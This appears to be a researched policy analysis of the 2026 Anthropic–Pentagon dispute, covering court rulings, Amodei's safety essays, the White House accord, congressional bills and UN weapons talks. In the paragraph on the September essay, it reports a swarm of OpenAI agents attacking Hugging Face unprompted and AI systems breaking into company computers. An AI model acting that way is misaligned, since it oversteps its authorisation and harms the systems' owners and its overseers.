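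The estimates came from Anthropic, which had good reason to make them large, though the government did not rebut them. Most of the loss never happened, because Lin suspended the broadest measures less than a month after the first announcement. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had risen since then. In April, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the appeals court accepted the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But the judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, and thought it mattered less than leaving the Pentagon free to choose its AI during a war.

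The publicity brought Anthropic new customers. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a policy brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes a surge in public use of Claude alongside caution among government contractors. A company that sells mainly to businesses and the public can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have had to accept Hegseth's terms immediately.

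The dispute also harmed contractors that had done nothing wrong. Their trade associations told Lin about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who had to rebuild products that used Claude. Nobody was sure what the orders forbade. Hegseth had banned all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the Justice Department told the court that the designation under the 2010 law was far narrower. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises the Justice Department's position that a contractor could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system. The designation that the appeals court upheld is stricter and bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

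The government's losses are harder to quantify. The military may have lost months of work, if the officers who warned Amodei were right. Other agencies gave up a tool they had no complaint about. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the company's models. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or procedure, and some of those companies may now decide that a defence contract isn't worth the risk.

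### The government's interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was defending the designations in court, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which is especially good at finding weaknesses in software. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it.

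If the reports are right, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was installing an Anthropic model a few weeks after Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin thought this was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. The government could reply that a model used to look for flaws in software is less dangerous than one in a weapons system, because an analyst can try another tool if the model refuses. But someone who feared hidden sabotage would be at least as worried about letting the company's software inspect their most secret systems.

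Harris and Cho write that the Commerce Department also reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Within four months, the government had treated Anthropic's technology as a security risk to the Pentagon, a useful defence for civilian agencies and something too sensitive to send abroad. These positions don't strictly contradict one another, but they suggest that the government wasn't applying a single assessment of the company.

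### Where the case stood in late 2026

By November the government's four measures stood as follows.

| Measure | What it did | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled that agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Told military suppliers to stop all business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down; the government did not defend it |
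| Designation under the 2010 law | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Excludes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the department | The appeals court upheld it |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA, it argues that the majority "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every contractor. It also argues that Hegseth ignored the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority overlooked direct evidence of retaliation. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that the company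 warned other American firms could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. His prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch, and full-court rehearings are rare.

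The conflict over due process is a better reason to expect one. In August the same appeals court ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". By Lin's summary, the government must tell a company in advance and let it answer the unclassified evidence, unless it can show a particular need for speed. A month later the majority in Anthropic's case decided that prompt notice after the exclusion was enough. Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest, which may distinguish the cases. But he had also given Anthropic three days to consider his offer and planned to keep using Claude for six months, so the urgency is hard to see.

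The judges also disagreed about whether to excuse the missing steps. The appeals majority excused them because it thought a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin refused because Hegseth might have decided differently if he had known that Anthropic could not reach the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Under the majority's approach, an official benefits from having made up his mind in advance, which hearings are meant to prevent.

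The California case may not be over either. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. It had already appealed her temporary March order to the appeals court for the western states, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the western court upholds Lin's findings on retaliation and the D.C. Circuit lets its own ruling stand, the Supreme Court will have a good reason to take up the dispute.

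### What a founder can expect from a government customer

A founder who sets limits has to expect that the government may buy from someone else. Lin and the appeals court both accepted this, and her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or renew a contract. The founder may also lose business from contractors, since the Pentagon can now bar them from using his model on Pentagon work. Offering a smooth handover didn't protect Anthropic from any of this, although it later helped convince Lin that the company had behaved reasonably.

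The courts have not settled whether the government may go further. Lin's ruling gives founders some protection against a ban across all agencies or a boycott by private companies, if they can show that officials were punishing them for what they said. Founders would be wise to keep their negotiations polite and in writing, because Amodei's emails were among Anthropic's best evidence. The emails made no difference in the Washington court, because the majority never doubted the company's good faith.

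The September ruling also makes it riskier to enforce a limit through software. Training the model to refuse the forbidden use would make a limit much stronger than a contract clause alone, but under the majority's reading, that training would be "manipulation" that the Pentagon can treat as a security risk. Unless the full court changes that reading, a founder who wants his limits to work will have to get the Pentagon to agree to the refusals in writing before he delivers the model.

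## How the companies carry safety warnings to the public, lawmakers and armed forces

A founder who can't get a limit into a contract can still try to persuade others that the limit is necessary. Safety outreach is a company's effort to tell the public, lawmakers and armed forces about AI's dangers and to win support for safeguards. Amodei does much of his outreach in writing and published four long essays in 2026. In January he wrote at length about what governments might do with AI, but by November he was mainly asking for laws on how companies build it.

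### Essays for the public

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worried about four uses of AI: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning. He feared that a government could use them to seize power or to make itself impossible to remove. He proposed that democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

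In this essay, Amodei draws "bright red lines" against domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which he considers entirely illegitimate. These differ from the two red lines in Anthropic's Pentagon terms. He puts autonomous weapons among the "harder lines to draw" because democracies may need them for defence, and he asks for caution and oversight.

To show why existing law is not enough, Amodei imagines the government recording every conversation held in public, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so much talk, but an AI system could transcribe it all and estimate how loyal most citizens are. He would support new civil liberties laws against this, or even a constitutional amendment. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

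He shared the 38-page essay with journalists before publication. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led with his warning that superhuman AI could cause civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to slow down for two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could outrun people's ability to control them. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour, but he now thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

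His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already agreed about the danger in 2023, when they signed a one-sentence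 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The clearest result of the essay is Altman's new promise to admit evaluators.

Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto.

The essays' effect on public opinion is harder to judge. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. The rise came around the time ChatGPT appeared, well before the 2026 essays. By September 2026 people also had other reasons to worry. Alberto thinks safety concerns had already gone mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and AI systems broke into several companies' computers. He sees this as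 one reason Amodei could expect a good reception.

### Requests to lawmakers

AI founders have been asking Congress for regulation since at least 2023. In May of that year Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, and Amodei testified two months later. But when Altman returned to the Senate in 2025, he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

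In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought detailed rules might miss the real dangers, so it began by asking only for transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois. This is the most concrete policy result the company claims, though other groups also campaigned for the laws. The laws give the public more information about how companies test their models, but they do not limit how the Pentagon uses those models.

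In the same essay, Amodei asked for much more. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. He proposed that qualified outsiders be required to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, under rules meant to prevent political favouritism. He may have insisted on those rules because the government that would hold this power had just tried to punish Anthropic.

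Amodei also said he wanted Congress to restrict the two uses he had refused the Pentagon. He thought courts, legislation and senior officials should control autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them. A judge or legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to recognise legitimate authority. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in police work, and stop the government from buying personal data for bulk analysis.

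The off switch addresses his fear that a few people could control an army of obedient drones. It would do little to stop a drone from shooting the wrong person, because no judge could intervene in the seconds before it fires.

These proposals became less prominent later in the year.

| Amodei's essay | Main request | On autonomous weapons | On domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Limits on how democracies use AI, among other safeguards | Caution, and oversight that may extend beyond the executive | A hard line, backed by new law |
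| June | Mandatory testing of the most powerful models | Accountability rules and a ban on domestic use | An end to bulk analysis of purchased data |
| September | Slower progress, with evaluators inside companies | Not among the three steps | Not among the three steps |
| November | A law on testing and on the pace of development | Not among the five principles | Not among the five principles |

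Amodei had good reasons to change the subject, since the attack on Hugging Face happened in July. But in February he had told CBS that Anthropic would keep its position only until Congress acted. The law he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would leave the questions of weapons and surveillance open even if Congress passed all of it. In June Anthropic had promised money to support its proposals on testing and job losses, while its ideas on weapons and surveillance appeared in a list for lawmakers to consider.

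Companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major personal donor to Leading the Future, a group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes many state AI laws. OpenAI asks lawmakers for democratic oversight, but Brockman's donations help fund campaigns against some of the people who want to provide it.

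Outside Congress, the companies can cite an order on frontier models that Trump issued in early June. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called it an important step. Amodei described it as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. He thinks minds in Washington changed mainly because Mythos made the danger hard to deny, and he doesn't credit his own essays.

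Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. China sits on the Council, so the briefing gave them a chance to argue for cooperation in front of the government that Amodei most wants to constrain. Amodei later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline resulted from a Chinese state visit, and there is no public evidence that the briefing influenced it.

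### The White House accord

Six days after the UN briefing, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei was one of them, although an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of his company four days earlier. The others were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

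The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

1. technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or might break into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

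Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei presents the accord as support for his proposal for evaluators, and its third layer is similar. But he wants evaluators to work inside a company, look at how it trains its models and report incidents. Under the accord, an outsider would only assess whether the company's controls work. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could presumably choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the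 text allows for these standards to become law later.

None of the four layers deals specifically with targeting, autonomous weapons or surveillance. The first layer would also be hard to apply to military customers, since Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov. Executives from Microsoft and Palantir, two companies that have brought AI models into military systems, attended the meeting but did not sign.

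### Telling the armed forces how models fail

Anthropic gave its most specific warnings in private, to the Pentagon officials who could act on them. In his emails to Emil Michael, Amodei based his case against the two disputed uses on what Anthropic had seen in training and testing Claude.

Pentagon officials still did not accept the limits, perhaps because Amodei defended them on two grounds. An official who hears that a model often misidentifies targets can order more tests. But testing could not resolve Anthropic's other objection, recorded by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". While the talks continued, newspapers quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He was treating Amodei's warning about a product as an attempt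 to control its use.

Anthropic's offer of joint research could have let both sides treat the reliability of autonomous weapons as a separate technical question. Amodei told CBS that the company had proposed building prototypes in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said the Pentagon was not interested "unless they could do whatever they want right from the beginning". That is only Amodei's account of the Pentagon's reasons, but both sides lost a chance to collect evidence on whether he was right about reliability.

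Anthropic had more success with the National Nuclear Security Administration. In August 2025 it announced a filter, developed with the agency and designed to separate dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. The agency knew which information was dangerous, Anthropic knew how to build the filter, and neither wanted to help outsiders build a bomb. The project did not require them to agree on who controls military operations. But the agency later followed Trump's order to stop using Claude.

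OpenAI relies more on having its own staff near the customer. It says it at first held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready. Its cleared engineers and safety researchers can presumably now warn officers about problems as they arise. OpenAI also announced in March that the Pentagon would convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers, policy officials and operational staff. It expects the group to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security, but does not say that the group will have any power over what the Pentagon deploys.

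In June 2025 four technology executives joined the US Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer. The other two came from Meta and Palantir. These officers could tell commanders where language models fail, but the Army recruited them to help it adopt technology faster, so they may not advise it to slow down.

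### Why critics doubt the warnings

Anthropic sells the technology it warns about, so when it says that technology could overwhelm an army, it is also telling people that its product is powerful. Quartz wrote that the January essay read partly as "a positioning statement". Other critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition or pointed to its Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

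The September essay strengthened the suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had confidentially filed draft papers with the US regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's speed tends to protect whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and thinks people should take the warnings seriously enough to stop trusting Amodei with so much power.

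Amodei acknowledges the accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators, but says Anthropic has kept informing the public despite them. In June he rejected the industry's idea that AI needs "better marketing", saying people worry because the risks are real. In January he also listed AI companies among the dangers, just below undemocratic countries with large data centres, because they could use their products to manipulate millions of customers.

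A warning is more believable when it works against the interests of the person giving it. By that test, Amodei's refusal in February is strong evidence of sincerity, since it put a large part of Anthropic's government business at risk. A company that lets evaluators in also risks embarrassment from what they may report. Calls for a coordinated slowdown are weaker evidence. The restrictions on Mythos are hard to judge. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting the model to trusted partners, but the limits also made the model sound formidable to banks still waiting for access.

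Amodei has another answer, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that if Anthropic adopts a good practice, rivals will copy it to compete for staff and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these messages, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. On this theory, Anthropic has more influence on safety when it is ahead, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

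In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi finds the recruiting method clever but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He thinks Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its best safety practices are still far from adequate. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is good evidence that companies copy each other, but it doesn't show that the copying is worth the extra speed.

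### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change was probably a response to competition rather than a concession to the Pentagon, though the timing looks bad. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its rivals went ahead. The pledge concerned the training of new models, while Hegseth wanted fewer limits on the use of existing ones, and Anthropic must have started rewriting the policy before that meeting.

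This is the replacement argument again, and Amodei had declined to act on it that same week, when he refused the Pentagon's terms knowing that other companies would accept them. He could say that the cases differ, since refusing one customer costs Anthropic some revenue, whereas a long pause might leave it with no influence over how the industry develops. Still, the change damaged his reputation for keeping his word when doing so hurts his company.

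Amodei gave a more general defence of flexible policies in June. He argued that a company that fixes its safety requirements too early may spend 95 per cent of its effort on ones that matter little and miss the biggest dangers, and he said Anthropic had seen this problem in its own policy. That is a good reason to revise the requirements, but it doesn't explain why a company should carry on when it knows that its safeguards are inadequate.

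The calls he made later in the year for a slowdown are consistent with the new policy, because they depend mostly on other companies and governments slowing down too. But in November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic can withdraw this promise on its own, just as it dropped an earlier pledge in February.

### Warnings cited against Anthropic in court

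The Pentagon's official record for its action against Anthropic contains 88 pages of Amodei's January essay and an interview he gave to the New York Times in February. Officials had read his arguments and kept them as evidence of his attitude. Both courts held that the Constitution protects such advocacy, but the government's supporters still used what he said.

In April the America First Policy Institute told the appeals court that a company cannot "market itself as indispensable to the future" and then decide when the country may use its technology for defence, as its chief legal affairs officer put it in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026). In November the institute urged the court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threat frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026).

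Amodei's warnings are about frontier models in general, so they give the Pentagon as much reason to worry about the products it bought from OpenAI and Google as about his own company's. If AI is as powerful as he says, there is also a natural case for elected officials to control it and for the Pentagon to be wary of a supplier with its own ideas about how AI should be used. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

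The same warnings also brought Anthropic allies. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees supported both of Anthropic's red lines in a brief to the California court. The employees told the judge that the best current AI systems could not safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. They build AI systems for Anthropic's competitors, so their agreement counts for more than another statement from Amodei.

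Nearly two dozen former senior military officers and service secretaries also filed a brief. They objected to the government's misuse of its powers but did not argue that Anthropic was right about its models. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the appeals court that companies could not keep their safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

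A cautious company might decide to say less about what its models could do. The state laws that Anthropic supported make this harder because they now require developers to publish information about their safety procedures and tests. Opponents will be able to quote those disclosures too, both from Anthropic and from its competitors.

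## How far companies can change military rules

A military norm is a shared expectation, written or not, about how armed forces should act. Anthropic's two limits never became norms, because they applied to a single customer and that customer switched to other suppliers. A founder's limit outlasts the founder's contract only if others adopt it. The Pentagon could write it into every supplier's contract, testers could add it to the standards a weapon must meet, Congress could make it law, or governments could agree on it by treaty.

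### The same terms for every supplier

A contract term becomes a norm in stages. One company wins a limit on how its technology can be used, the Pentagon gives the company's rivals the same wording, and the limit ends up in the department's standard contract. After a few years, officers making plans assume that certain uses are prohibited, and few remember that the rule began because one company demanded it.

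In February 2026, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. There is no public sign that the Pentagon offered those terms to others, and Google's reported terms are looser than OpenAI's. The Pentagon's own wording spread instead. The January memorandum turned "any lawful use" from one request into a general requirement within months, because the Pentagon wrote the wording and could refuse to buy from any company that objected.

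The Pentagon would find it much harder to reject a limit that every leading supplier insisted on. It could do without Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to sign, but it would have had no such alternative if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two exceptions. Each company has a reason to give way first, however, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose two equally good suppliers compete for Pentagon business worth 10 to a company that wins all of it. Each also puts a value of 3 on the limit holding. If both insist on the limit, the Pentagon accepts it and splits the business between them. If only one insists, the other takes all the business and the limit fails.

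| | B insists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A gives way** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Company A does better by giving way whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B insists, and 5 instead of 0 if B gives way. B is in the same position, so both give way and end up with 5, although each would have got 8 if both had insisted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

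The outcome changes if the companies care enough about the limit. If the limit is worth v to each company, insisting together is worth 5 + v and deserting a rival that insists is worth 10, so neither company gains by deserting once v is above 5. With n suppliers, each one's share of the business is 10 ÷ n, and v has to exceed 10 − 10 ÷ n. According to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had accepted AI from eight companies on classified systems by 1 May. With eight suppliers, v has to exceed 8.75. Each supplier the Pentagon adds makes a common front less likely, whatever its other reasons for adding them.

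Even companies that care a great deal need to trust each other. If v is 6, A should insist only if it thinks the chance that B will also insist is above 83 per cent. Below that, the risk of standing alone is too great. If the government also punishes a company that stands alone, reducing its payoff by 4, the required chance rises to 90 per cent. The designation of Anthropic therefore weakened the position of companies that the Pentagon never threatened.

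The example assumes that the Pentagon would accept a limit if every company insisted on it. The Pentagon could instead run an open model on its own computers, where no supplier could object, or use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened. The example also leaves out staff and customers, who can make it harder for a company to give in, as they did at OpenAI in March.

### What competition law allows

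Companies could try to escape the dilemma by signing an agreement with each other, but American competition law makes that dangerous. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell except on agreed terms is a standard example. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had together stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city paid them more. It did so even though their customer was a government and they argued that better pay would improve the defence of poor people. In 1978 the Court had rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

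AI companies would have a better case than the lawyers, because a ban on surveillance wouldn't raise anyone's fees and the Court has protected boycotts with political aims. Still, few executives would want to make that argument in court, since the Justice Department, which decides whom to prosecute, is part of the same government as their customer.

Some kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies can each adopt the same limit, as long as they decide independently. They can also lobby together for a law. The Pentagon, as the buyer, can offer every company identical terms, so OpenAI's request probably carried little legal risk. OpenAI made the request to the Pentagon and had no agreement with its rivals.

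The technology industry did act together to support Anthropic, but it avoided the question of which military uses are acceptable. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations argued to the Washington appeals court that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding about national security, and that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Their arguments are about procedure, the cost of compliance and free speech, and would apply just as well if a company had refused to lower its prices.

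### Limits written as tests

A military that rejects a company's prohibition on some uses of its models may still accept a test of how reliably they work. If the company reports how its models fail, independent researchers can design tests for those failures, and the Pentagon can make a good result a condition of buying. Allied forces that want compatible equipment may then require the same result. Officers can support such a test without accepting that a supplier has any moral authority over them, as long as they agree that a weapon that hits the wrong vehicles is a bad weapon.

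The weak point of these tests is the pass mark, because someone has to decide how many wrongful attacks are too many, and a supplier that helps write the test has an interest in a mark its own model can reach. Tests also do nothing about surveillance, and they need staff to run them. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. That same year, a Senate committee wanted the office to check how autonomous weapons perform against enemies who adapt.

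Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing, and OpenAI's contract repeats the requirement. But the Pentagon has not published a maximum error rate for weapons. In March it promised a working group of AI companies and officials, but it has not announced any role for the group in setting that limit.

The Senate committee's most useful idea for testers is a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Airlines have kept such records for decades, and engineers learn from near misses before a fatal accident happens. Both sides of the February dispute lacked evidence of how often military AI systems go wrong in service, and the record would provide it. Anthropic can't see how Claude performs on the Pentagon's networks, so it would benefit only if officials let suppliers read the entries about their own models.

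### Bills in Congress

A law would remove the prisoner's dilemma, because no company could win business by conceding. It would also bind future defense secretaries, who can rewrite a directive or a standard contract on their own authority. To pass one, a sponsor has to persuade a committee to adopt the idea, usually as part of the annual defense authorization act. Both chambers then have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it.

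Several Democrats introduced bills on military AI in the early summer of 2026, including Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced the most successful one on 8 June. Two days later the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act, and Arms Control Today reports that the draft's sections on autonomy largely follow the Reed and Coons bill.

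The draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law and give more content to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A system would have to:

- let a person supervise it, step in and end its operation;
- include a fail-safe that restores manual control;
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- keep records of how it selected its targets.

The draft is looser than Anthropic's limit. A group of drones that picks its own targets would probably pass if an officer could watch and call it off. But the draft would be an obstacle to a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. The records could also help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab, provided the final wording covers targeting software as well as weapons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

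The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties sought that ban in 2023, long before the Anthropic dispute, so no AI company can claim much credit for it. The committee left out Gillibrand's further proposal to keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets. Amodei most wants Congress to act on domestic surveillance, but the draft gives him less on that than on his other concerns. Its protections against surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

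None of this had become law by the start of December. The House passed its own version of the defence act by 216 votes to 212 in July. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, and the Senate has not returned to the bill since, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and Congress has to start again.

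Starting again in the new Congress might suit supporters of limits, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the committee that writes the Senate's next defence bill. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* nevertheless urged Congress to act in this year's bill, and there is a case for not waiting. President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report majorities of about 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A limit is more likely to become law inside a defence act that he wants to sign for other reasons than in a separate bill.

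The dispute with Anthropic probably helped put military AI on Congress's agenda, since most of these bills appeared within about four months of it. But their language on autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon's own directive. Amodei can fairly say that he drew attention to a gap in the law, though Congress has so far tended to fill it with rules the Pentagon already accepts.

### The talks in Geneva

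The main international route is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Government experts first draft the elements of a rule, the members then agree to negotiate on them, and each country decides whether to accept the result. The members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can stop the process.

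In the spring of 2026 the experts seemed to be making progress. During one week in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on their draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to the peace group WILPF. The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that attack without human intervention, ThePrint reported. The word "appropriate" gives armies as much discretion as it does in American policy.

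By September the American position had hardened. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and that it formally asked at least six countries for support. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. The United States and Russia both proposed late changes and deletions to the draft. The chairman of the expert group later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the experts had still adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

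The decision fell to the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty and finishing within a year. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The chairman had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words. Shortly before five on Saturday morning, they settled for a weaker mandate. Members will try "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's report.

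Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in October for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both views have some merit. The experts may now draft an actual instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, which they could not do before. But Russia or the United States can block the result in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

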